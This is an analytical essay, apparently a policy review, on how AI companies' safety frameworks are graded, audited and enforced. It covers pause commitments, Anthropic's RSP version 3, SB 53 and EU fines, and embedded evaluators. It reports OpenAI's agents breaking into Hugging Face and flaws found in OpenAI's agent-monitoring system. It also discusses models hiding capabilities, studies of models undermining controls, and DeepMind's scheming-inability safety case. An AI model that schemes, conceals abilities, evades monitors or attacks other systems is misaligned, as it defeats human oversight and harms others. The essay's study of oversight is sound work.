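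The usual defence of discretionary wording is that nobody yet knows which safeguards will work. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may be pragmatic, and note that outside audits could hold a company to account even without firm public promises. But uncertainty is a better reason for discretion over which safeguards to use than over whether to have working ones before release. A company that doesn't know which filter will work can reasonably keep its choice open and still promise not to release the model until it has one that does.

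### Promises to pause

A promise to stop development or deployment is the most expensive one in a framework, and no company scores above 50% for it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI share that top score, though their promises were very different:

- OpenAI would "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until it had adequate safeguards, but its framework didn't cover withdrawing a model already in use.
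- Anthropic would pause the training of more capable models and, as a last resort, withdraw released ones. Its language on deployment was weaker.
- Meta would stop development if its safeguards failed, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.
- xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

xAI's promise contains a "may" and a condition that xAI would interpret itself, so it's hard to see why it deserves the same mark as OpenAI's. METR lists xAI among the companies with no conditions for halting development. The mark and METR's listing could both be right, since shutting down a running system is different from stopping work on the next one, but METR's listing is more useful to someone who wants to know whether xAI would pause.

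In its 2023 policy, Anthropic made an unusually clear promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't comply with its own safety procedures in time. The blogger Zvi quotes this promise in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, whereas the 2024 version had a much broader marginal-risk clause about competitors with weaker safeguards.

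In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the general promise. Anthropic replaced it with commitments that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
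| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, with delays if necessary |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

For now, a model counts as "highly capable" only if it could double the pace of AI progress. A model that could help a beginner make a pathogen but couldn't speed up AI progress that much wouldn't qualify. Anthropic promises to maintain at least its existing protections against that danger.

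The table also leaves out the most worrying situation, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, although it considers the situation likely enough to prepare for. It can still choose to pause, but outsiders have no commitment to hold it to.

### The dispute over version 3

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

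Anthropic also found that crossing a threshold didn't provide the clear evidence it had hoped would persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models tend to be available by the time such studies finish.

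Anthropic had also hoped that governments would be helping to impose safeguards across the industry by the time the strictest ones became necessary. That hasn't happened, and some of those safeguards may be impossible for a company to implement alone. RAND, for example, describes its highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would violate the spirit of the policy. It was right to reject that option, because the policy would have still looked like a promise without committing the company to anything.

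Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". But he points out that the company could always revise the policy, and says it always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That last claim fits the 2024 version better than the 2023 one, which had only the emergency exception.

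Most critics object to the broken promise more than to the new policy. In the LessWrong comments on Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Another commenter argues that people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the rule that linked dangerous capabilities to a pause. The commenter adds that some people had relied on that rule when making career decisions.

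Karnofsky replies that people should expect a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically. He also says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Habryka's account is fairly specific, though outsiders can't check private conversations.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. He now says that he was right about the text and never claimed the conditions wouldn't change. Habryka answers that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Hubinger is talking about how clear the rule was, and Habryka about how hard it was to change. A grader should score these qualities separately, since the 2023 promise was clear but easy to change.

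Not all the critics want the old promise back. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it but should be held accountable for breaking its word. Zvi prefers an open change to a quiet one on the day of a launch, but thinks Anthropic's new commitments deserve less trust. Sam Bowman of Anthropic replies that these commitments still have some force because they include more transparency that outsiders can verify. One commenter on LessWrong is surprised that so few people mention how much money Anthropic's leaders stand to make. That financial interest is a good reason not to leave a decision about pausing entirely to them, though it doesn't show that their reasoning is wrong.

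A promise that a company can revoke may still affect what it does. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop better filters for content about biological and chemical weapons, which it put in place in May 2025. This is the company's own account, and it concerns safeguards it could afford. The new policy relies more on what Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals. These might also prompt work the company can afford, but they are less likely to stop a profitable launch.

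GovAI suggests Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level. These would burden the company much less than a pause, and an outsider with access to the company could easily check them.

A company could also make its framework harder to change by requiring advance notice. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. If Anthropic had to give three months' notice, it couldn't weaken a rule to allow a launch planned for the following week. The notice requirement could exempt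 changes that make the policy stricter.

### Fines in California and the EU

SB 53 allows California's attorney general to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Violations include a company's breach of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a breach.

Some violations would be easy to prove. If the invented company promises a filter that stops 99 out of 100 attempts and releases the model with one that stops 90, it has broken its framework. But if it promises to "strengthen safeguards as appropriate", the attorney general would have to show that the company's idea of "appropriate" was wrong. It's unclear how a court would count violations. If the company uses the weak filter for 30 days, that could be one violation or 30, with a maximum fine of $1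 million or $30 million.

Either amount is small for the companies involved. The duty to publish a framework applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of revenue. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that used $200 million of computing power, the caps would have been $20 million and $60 million.

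The EU can impose much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a model's risks or withdraw the model from the market. These powers enforce the Act, not the voluntary Code of Practice, but a signatory that ignored its own framework would find it harder to use the Code as evidence that it complies with the Act.

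SB 53 also turns one of the governance criteria, protected reporting, into law. It bans retaliation against employees who report safety risks and requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, as the National Law Review explained in a July 2026 guide. This could be one of the law's more useful effects, because most companies scored 10% or less for protected reporting in 2025, and an employee is much more likely than the attorney general to notice that someone has switched off a filter.

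There is little evidence yet of how strictly anyone will enforce these rules. The National Law Review's guide to companies' duties sets out the penalties but mentions no case in which the attorney general has sought one, though such a guide might leave that out. The EU's power to fine these providers is only months old. From 2027, California will publish annual summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports, but because these will be anonymised, outsiders may not be able to connect a problem to a particular company's framework.

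### Do penalties lead companies to promise less?

If a company can be fined for breaking a promise but not for leaving it out, its lawyers will prefer a shorter and vaguer framework. The legal documents that Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate from their voluntary policies allow a rough test of this prediction, with mixed results.

However, Anthropic and OpenAI cover more risks in their legal documents than in their voluntary ones. Anthropic's legal framework includes cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which version 3.0 of its voluntary policy leaves out, and OpenAI covers manipulation only in its legal document. SB 53 and the EU Code specify risks that a framework must address, so legal pressure seems to have made the lists longer.

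The claim gets some support from how much the documents contain. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of its legal framework because the voluntary policy was more comprehensive. A company that worries about fines can put its ambitious promises in a document it calls voluntary, which makes it less clear whether anyone can enforce them.

The weakened promises are poor evidence that penalties caused companies to weaken them. xAI changed "would" to "may" in August 2025 and Google DeepMind loosened its framework in September, before California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September. Both companies may have expected the law, but they evidently didn't need a fine in force to make their promises vaguer. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment after the law took effect, but by then it had a separate document for SB 53, and a fine of $1 million is tiny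 compared with the cost of a long pause. Its stated worry about competitors is a much more plausible explanation.

A better test would track the wording of individual promises in both a company's voluntary policy and its legal framework. If the policy says the company "will" apply a safeguard and the framework says it "may", the threat of a fine probably affected the wording. If both documents become vaguer together, competition or changing views about risk are more likely causes.

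Anthropic argues that SB 53 ensures that companies can't quietly abandon their safety practices when competition intensifies. The law doesn't stop a large developer from weakening a promise, but the developer has to update its published framework within 30 days of a material change, so people should be able to see what it has done. Anthropic has also proposed that federal law should make it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it is following its framework. Companies would then have less reason to make vague promises, because a company that broke a promise could avoid this penalty by admitting it. But such a law would also protect people less if the company admitted the breach and carried on.

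The law can avoid the problem by setting a minimum that doesn't depend on what a company promises. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York's RAISE Act, as it stood before the governor signed it, would have banned releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A company couldn't have weakened that duty by rewriting its framework, though a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

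## How much outside scrutiny should a framework provide for?

A regulator can act on a broken promise only if somebody discovers it. Most of the evidence is inside the company, so graders also look at how much of it outsiders can see and what they are allowed to say about it.

### Four jobs for outsiders

Rubrics tend to group several kinds of checking under "transparency" or "external scrutiny", but each kind needs different information.

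| What outsiders do | What they can find out | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Read what the company publishes | What it has promised and why | The framework, its pass marks and the reasoning behind them |
| Review whether the framework would work | Whether following it would keep risk acceptable | Threat models, risk estimates and evidence about the safeguards |
| Audit whether the company follows it | Whether staff did what the framework requires | Internal records, system logs and private interviews |
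| Check the test results | Whether the model can do more than the company reports | The model itself, preferably without safeguards, plus test materials and computing power |

Suppose the invented company reports that its model scored 58% on the pathogen test, below the 60% threshold, and releases the model without the extra filter. Someone who read the framework would see that the company had applied its rule correctly. An expert reviewer might object that a model could help a beginner at scores well below 60%. An auditor would confirm that the test took place on time and the right manager signed off on it. But only a tester with access to the model could discover that better instructions raise its score to 66%.

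Alaga and colleagues want companies to publish frameworks in enough detail for a third party to implement them, which is a demanding standard. They also want independent experts to review a framework when the company drafts it and whenever it changes, and auditors to check compliance regularly, perhaps once a year. Their rubric has no separate indicator for independent testing. This is a gap because an auditor can confirm that a company followed every step of a procedure even if the procedure produced the wrong score.

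### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues give G42 90% and Anthropic 75% for external audit. Both companies had promised to commission outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks, but Anthropic's promise covered only procedure. Its current policy keeps that limit, with a third party checking about once a year whether the company followed the main procedural commitments, "not substantive outcomes".

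No company scores above 25% for getting outside input into its evaluation protocols, the plans for how it will test its models. Getting this input takes few resources and can prevent a lot of trouble later, since a badly designed test can produce a reassuring score no matter who runs it.

All twelve companies score 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Without this promise, a company could hire an evaluator and publish only the flattering findings.

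Anthropic has since made part of this commitment. Under its current policy, outside reviewers of its Risk Reports can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The company would now deserve a score above 0%, though these terms apply only to formal external reviews.

Anthropic has to hold an external review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. According to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Trust had not asked. Anthropic also has to hold a review when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version has so much removed that readers can't judge its conclusions. GovAI calls that capability threshold "a very high bar".

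The rule gives Anthropic a good reason to redact less. Like its old promise to pause, though, it also gives Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model has crossed the threshold. The policy ties the compulsory review to a model, but Anthropic's November 2026 disclosure was about its overall rate of progress, so it's unclear whether that disclosure triggers a review.

### What a compliance review would involve

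Homewood and colleagues compare six types of firm that could check whether a company follows its framework, and they rate none of the six highly on every criterion.

| Reviewer | Knowledge of frontier AI | Risk management | Experience of compliance reviews | Handling of sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
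| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |

An accounting firm and an evaluation firm could do the review together, for example with the accounting firm hiring the evaluation firm as a subcontractor. The accountants know how to collect and protect evidence, and the evaluators can tell whether a test was good. However, each firm can blame the other if the review misses something.

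Homewood and colleagues describe a range of reviews. In the cheapest, a Big Four firm reads high-level documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and grades the company against the framework's own wording. The company chooses when to hold the review, announces that it took place, and doesn't have to delay anything if the result is bad.

In the most thorough version, accountants and technical specialists also examine logs, interview staff and test systems every year. The company publishes a summary and gives governments and large customers the details in confidence. It delays certain launches until it has fixed the most important failures.

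Homewood and colleagues think a leading company could manage the least demanding kind of outside review as its first. They may be right, but such a review wouldn't find much. If an engineer switched off the pathogen filter for months, a reviewer who read only the board minutes could miss it. A grader should therefore give very little credit for the words "independent audit" unless the framework also specifies what the auditor will see.

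How a company reports the result also makes a big difference. Software companies often advertise a security certificate but show the full audit report only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. Nuclear plants can disclose that their industry body reviewed them, but the findings stay secret. Homewood and colleagues accept that such an announcement gives outsiders only minimal assurance. They suggest that the reviewer could write the public summary instead of the company, which would make it harder to leave out bad news.

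A thorough review costs more than the auditor's fee. Senior managers have to negotiate the terms, staff have to give interviews, and lawyers may have to monitor what the reviewers read. Some of these costs are the same for companies of any size, so they burden small developers more. A company can save money by reviewing itself and fixing the obvious problems before the auditors arrive.

The timing of outside reviews also involves a trade-off. If the company picks the date, it can wait until everything looks good. If the date is fixed each year, staff may behave well for a few weeks and then stop. A review before each major release would at least encourage good behaviour when the danger is greatest, but companies will probably resist it because it could delay the launch.

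### Has anyone published one?

No company appears to have published a third-party review of whether it followed its safety framework. Anthropic promises to commission such reviews, but its promise doesn't mention publishing them, so an unpublished one may exist. Anthropic found the lapses it reported in 2024 through its own review.

The closest example of such scrutiny is a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected safeguards in use, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

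The outside researchers who tested OpenAI's AI monitoring system in a pilot review had a lot of access but much less freedom to publish. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. They expect future evaluations to be more open. The pilot also checked only one safeguard, so a good result would not have shown that OpenAI was following its Preparedness Framework.

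### Duties and pledges in 2026

The EU Code goes furthest on independent testing. A company must have qualified outside evaluators test its model for the main dangers, in addition to its own tests. It can skip outside testing if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

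Illinois' SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, predicts that independent AI auditors will work like financial accounting firms, verifying both safety protocols and compliance with the law. California has a registry of auditors, which should make it easier to find an auditor and check who they are, but doesn't by itself make a company hire one. SB 53 asks large developers only to describe how they approach third-party assessment.

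Companies have made voluntary promises too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA pledged in a September 2026 White House accord to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could meet this pledge with an evaluator who tests a model for dangerous abilities but doesn't check whether the company keeps its promises, or with an auditor who checks the promises but doesn't test the model.

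Anthropic went further that month and pledged to have embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company with about as much access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

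The terms vary a lot between the four. The table draws on ITPro, two announcements (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*), and a critical Mother Jones article, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will study | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they talk to and can withhold some information |
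| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | "Deep access"; mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish findings |

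Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. This seems right, because an assessor who needs approval for each conversation may never hear about a problem that an employee could learn of from colleagues and ask about directly.

The pilot improves on the summer's publication terms in one way, by letting Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions it works under and how they limit its findings. If OpenAI refuses to show Apollo something important, readers should at least be able to learn that the assessment has a gap.

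As described, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework, so a grader shouldn't count them as a compliance audit. They study models, tests and monitoring, which may well be more useful for safety at the moment. Transluce's project comes closest to providing outside input into how a company tests, which Stelling and colleagues found missing everywhere.

An assessor the company invites can also see only what the company agrees to show, but in a lawsuit, a court can order the company to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in November, citing the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company.

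### Secrets and dangerous details

AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could take what they learn to a competitor. The worry has some basis, since an evaluator with access to training code could learn things a rival would pay a great deal for. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is only about a dozen a year, but the theft of one dangerous model could do more harm than all of them combined.

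Other industries have ways to reduce the risk. A company can vet reviewers as it would new staff, record every file they open and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. OpenAI did much the same in the summer pilot, where the researchers had escorts and used company devices that never left the building. A company with these precautions can't easily use secrecy as a reason to refuse all access.

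Deciding what the public should see is harder. Nobody outside the company needs the exact wording that gets past a pathogen filter, but a company can also call a finding hazardous because it is embarrassing. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* proposes letting the company correct errors and point out security risks, while an independent security expert decides what to withhold. The published version would still contain the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and a record of any important disagreement.

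Anthropic's rules for external reviews are fairly close to this. The reviewer sees nearly everything and comments publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable. Without such a review, readers have to trust the company that they are. TNW describes an incident that Anthropic redacted from a report. But Anthropic's model, Claude, had read the account, judged it important and concluded that the company could publish it in some form. An outside reviewer could have told the public whether Claude was right.

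### Who pays and who is qualified

Most auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors, especially small firms with few other clients, want to keep large clients. An auditor that also sells consulting or model testing to the company has even more to lose. Evaluators told NPR that the balance of power with AI companies is lopsided. But an auditor that approves everything will eventually ruin its reputation, and companies usually want an auditor people trust.

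A pass from an auditor who is anxious to keep clients adds little evidence that a company follows its framework, even though the certificate looks the same as a strict auditor's. Suppose 80% of companies follow their frameworks, and every auditor passes those that do. If a strict auditor also passes 20% of the companies that don't, a pass raises the chance that a company is compliant from 80% to 95% (0.8 ÷ 0.84). If the auditor anxious to keep clients passes 80% of the non-compliant companies, a pass raises the chance only to 83% (0.8 ÷ 0.96).

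Anthropic's policy has sensible rules about who can review its Risk Reports. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, their organisation shouldn't depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies, and the Trust has to approve the choice. The policy doesn't set the same rules for the yearly compliance review, which is odd, since the conflict of interest is the same.

Goodfire's role in the OpenAI pilot raises a related problem. Goodfire will help researchers fix unwanted behaviour, but someone who has helped repair a model isn't the best person to certify that the repair succeeded. Graders can have conflicts of interest too. SaferAI, which gave G42 its 90%, had helped write G42's framework.

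The usual remedy is to have someone else, such as a regulator or an independent board, choose the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it could gain from stricter rules about who may do the work. The question is still fair, and Illinois has until 2028 to answer it.

Independence won't help much if nobody is competent to do the job. After the attack on Hugging Face, two researchers from METR and one from another non-profit had six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More people and more time would have helped, but few people have the necessary skills.

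Testing methods are also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative outside the settings in which researchers test a model. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. These limits are a reason to be modest about what an outside test shows, but they do little to justify leaving testing to the company, whose staff have the same weak methods and a stake in the result.

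### Does a procedural audit reassure people too much?

Anthropic's yearly review could confirm that the company published its Risk Reports on time, collected internal criticism and got the right signatures, but it would not establish whether the reports' arguments were good. Most people who hear that an AI company has "passed an independent safety audit" will assume that someone checked whether its models are safe.

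The danger grows as a framework becomes less specific. Under an early framework with fixed tests and safeguards, an auditor who checked the procedure also checked much of the substance. Anthropic has gradually replaced such lists with a requirement to argue that risk is low enough. A 2024 forum post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, accepts that it is hard to specify safeguards in advance, but points out that this makes procedural checks "super important". It calls for strong third-party auditing because the procedure at the time was little more than two executives deciding.

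There is still a good case for procedural audits. They are relatively cheap, they don't require agreement about how dangerous a model is, and they find real failures, such as the late round of tests that Anthropic's own 2024 review found. An auditor with access to system logs could also look for lapses like the one TNW reported, in which 133 million contractor conversations ran without bioweapon filters. A company that can't keep to its own schedule probably shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt on harder questions.

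Even a review of procedure can miss broken safeguards. Homewood and colleagues describe reviews in which the auditor tests a random sample of a company's controls, the specific checks that put its promises into practice. Suppose the company has 40 controls, two of them don't work, and the auditor samples ten. The chance of missing both is (30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39), or about 56%. The company is therefore more likely than not to get a clean report, even if one of the faulty controls is the pathogen filter, its most important safeguard.

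An auditor can avoid some of this by always testing the most important controls and sampling only the rest. The published result should also list what the auditor didn't examine. For the invented company, it might read: "We confirmed that the company ran the pathogen test and applied its 60% threshold. We did not repeat the test or assess whether 60% is low enough." Readers would be less likely to mistake this for a finding that the model is safe than if the result said only "passed".

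## Can a good score show that a framework is adequate to the risk?

A good score on Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria can't show that a framework is adequate to the risk. The criteria mostly measure procedural adequacy, which is whether a framework contains the steps that careful risk management needs, such as setting thresholds, testing models and checking safeguards. A framework is substantively adequate if following those steps would keep the risk acceptable. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their grading method can't detect a process that is well described but badly designed.

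If the invented company raised its pathogen threshold from 60% to a dangerous 95%, its score should stay about the same, because it would still have a measurable threshold, a matching safeguard and a person in charge. Anthropic had the highest overall score in the study, 34%, and the median was 18%, but even a score of 100% would not show that a company's thresholds are safe.

A low score is more informative than a high one. Stelling and colleagues chose practices that they think companies should document publicly, so they conclude that a framework with a low score "likely describes inadequate risk management". This is reasonable for a company with some of the world's most capable models. It's less convincing for Cohere, which came last with 8%, because a company whose models can't help anyone make a pathogen doesn't need a good pathogen filter. The scores don't adjust for how dangerous each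 company's models are.

Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies could become substantially safer by moving from the median to the peer ceiling, the 54% that a company would score by copying the best existing provision on every criterion. But this holds only "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", which nobody has shown. Different ratings also rank the same companies differently. Meta (21%) scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind (20%) on the 65 criteria, while AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. AI Lab Watch also rates practices outside the framework, which accounts for the gap, but at least one of the two rankings must be a poor guide to which company is safer.

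### Grading credibility without the evidence

The GovAI rubric's credibility criterion covers whether a framework is adequate to the risk, and Alaga and colleagues stress that matching current best practice isn't enough for a good grade. But the evidence a grader needs often doesn't exist yet.

According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies, too, lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable, linking a model's abilities to that level, and choosing safeguards to match. Many of their thresholds therefore don't rest on measurable evidence of harm.

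An audit helps if the company has good unpublished evidence. If the company doesn't know whether 60% is the right threshold either, the auditor will learn only that the company doesn't know.

The scale from A to F also has no grade for uncertainty. A grader who can't tell whether a framework would work may give it a C, which readers will take to mean that the framework is mediocre. A grade based on weak evidence can create a false sense of security, just as Alaga and colleagues warn that a framework based on weak evidence can.

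### The argument that no framework is good enough

Three researchers at MIRI think the existing frameworks fail at the main task of risk management. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, speak for themselves and not for the whole organisation. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. Their argument has four main premises:

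1. A company should estimate the total risk that its work poses to society, including from dangers it hasn't thought of, and stop if that risk is greater than the expected benefits.
2. The frameworks instead list dangers that somebody has identified and guard against those. None of them includes a process for estimating the probability of what the list leaves out.
3. A test can show that a model has an ability, but it can't show that the model lacks one. The model may do better with later improvements, or it may hide what it can do.
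4. The worst possible outcome is human extinction, so companies can't count on learning from their mistakes.

They conclude that the companies have no adequate strategy for catastrophic risk and aren't equipped to continue safely. They compare the situation to crossing a minefield. The frameworks help a company avoid the mines it can detect, and some help it get better at detecting mines, but almost nothing in the frameworks deals with the mines it can't detect yet.

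The second premise is the best part of the argument. In its policy at the time, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no single threat model it had left out represented "a substantial amount of risk". Collman and colleagues point out that many small risks can add up to a large one. If Anthropic had left out 50 independent threat models, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, it could truthfully have called each one small, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would have been about 5%.

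Collman and colleagues give persuasion as an example of a gap. Anthropic left it out of its commitments because it didn't understand highly persuasive models well enough. They argue that this lack of understanding is no reason to think the risk is low.

The demand for numbers is more debatable. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the rate at which tests miss dangers, and the remaining risk they would accept. They note that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. But nobody can measure the chance of human extinction by repeated testing, as an engineer can measure how often a valve fails. They accept that a company's number might be a guess, but argue that it is still useful because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 0.2% chance.

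A published guess would make it easier to see where people disagree, but a grader couldn't use it to judge whether the framework was adequate. If a company said 0.2% and its critics said 20%, the grader would have no good way to choose between them. The company would also have a strong incentive to guess low, as Collman and colleagues recognise.

Inferring what the companies believe from what they published is another weak point. A company whose framework has no risk estimate may still have made one, and its staff may not be confident. Collman and colleagues answer that companies have a reason to avoid making an honest estimate, because it would discourage investors and alarm politicians. That is plausible, but it's an argument about motives, and a company might instead make an alarming estimate and keep it private.

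Their standard is also too high for comparing frameworks. They want companies to prevent every error that could lead to extinction, everywhere and indefinitely. No framework could promise that, so a grader who used this standard would have to fail every company, however careful. The standard makes more sense for deciding whether anyone should build these systems, which is the question Collman and colleagues care about most.

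Some of their complaints are also out of date. OpenAI's first framework let the company keep developing a model that it still rated "high" risk after safeguards, and allowed "safety-enhancing" work on models above that level. The 2025 version has a firmer rule about halting. Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to the estimates that Collman and colleagues asked for. Neither change deals with unforeseen dangers.

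### Why procedure still matters

A good procedure is still worth having, even if it isn't enough. Some of the practices that Collman and colleagues admire in other industries are procedures. In the petroleum industry, for example, managers must either sign off on each known risk or have a plan to reduce it, and investigators of accidents and near misses try to identify previously unknown risks.

Written procedures also make failures easier to notice, and outsiders can check the procedures without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is. If a threshold turns out to be wrong, the company has a specific number to correct. Dropping procedural criteria and grading only on credibility would therefore be a mistake.

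How much a procedure achieves depends on its purpose. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between frameworks that help a company learn and frameworks that let outsiders hold it to account. They think current frameworks are better suited to learning. A rough threshold is acceptable in a document the company will keep improving, but less so when that document is the public's main assurance about a model already in use.

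Paperwork could also replace safety work. A company that wants a higher score can add a risk committee to its framework in an afternoon. Testing whether its filter stops a determined attacker might take months and earn no points on the committee criterion. Graders can reduce this risk by giving more weight to evidence about safeguards than to descriptions of committees.

### Arguing that a model is safe

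A safety case addresses adequacy more directly, because reviewers can look for flaws in the company's argument that its system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 and that industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them.

Google DeepMind has published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The argument has two steps. First, a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans. Second, tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both steps are right, the conclusion holds whatever the model's goals are.

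Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this safety case for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises its clear structure and Google DeepMind's decision to publish it, but reports serious gaps:

- It doesn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from one incident.
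- It covers "internal deployment" without making clear whether that means a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- It relies on the claim that humans under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, but supports this with little more than a short paragraph.
- It doesn't explain what would make the argument expire, even though developers want models to become more aware of their situation because this makes them more useful.

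The reviewers challenge the first step of the argument with two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software release caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million.

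The CrowdStrike example is a good one because a harmful change that gets through ordinary review once can do enormous damage. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both failures were accidents, so they don't show how much stealth a model would need to cause one on purpose. Even so, the two cases show that Google DeepMind needs a better argument for requiring the stealth of the most skilled humans.

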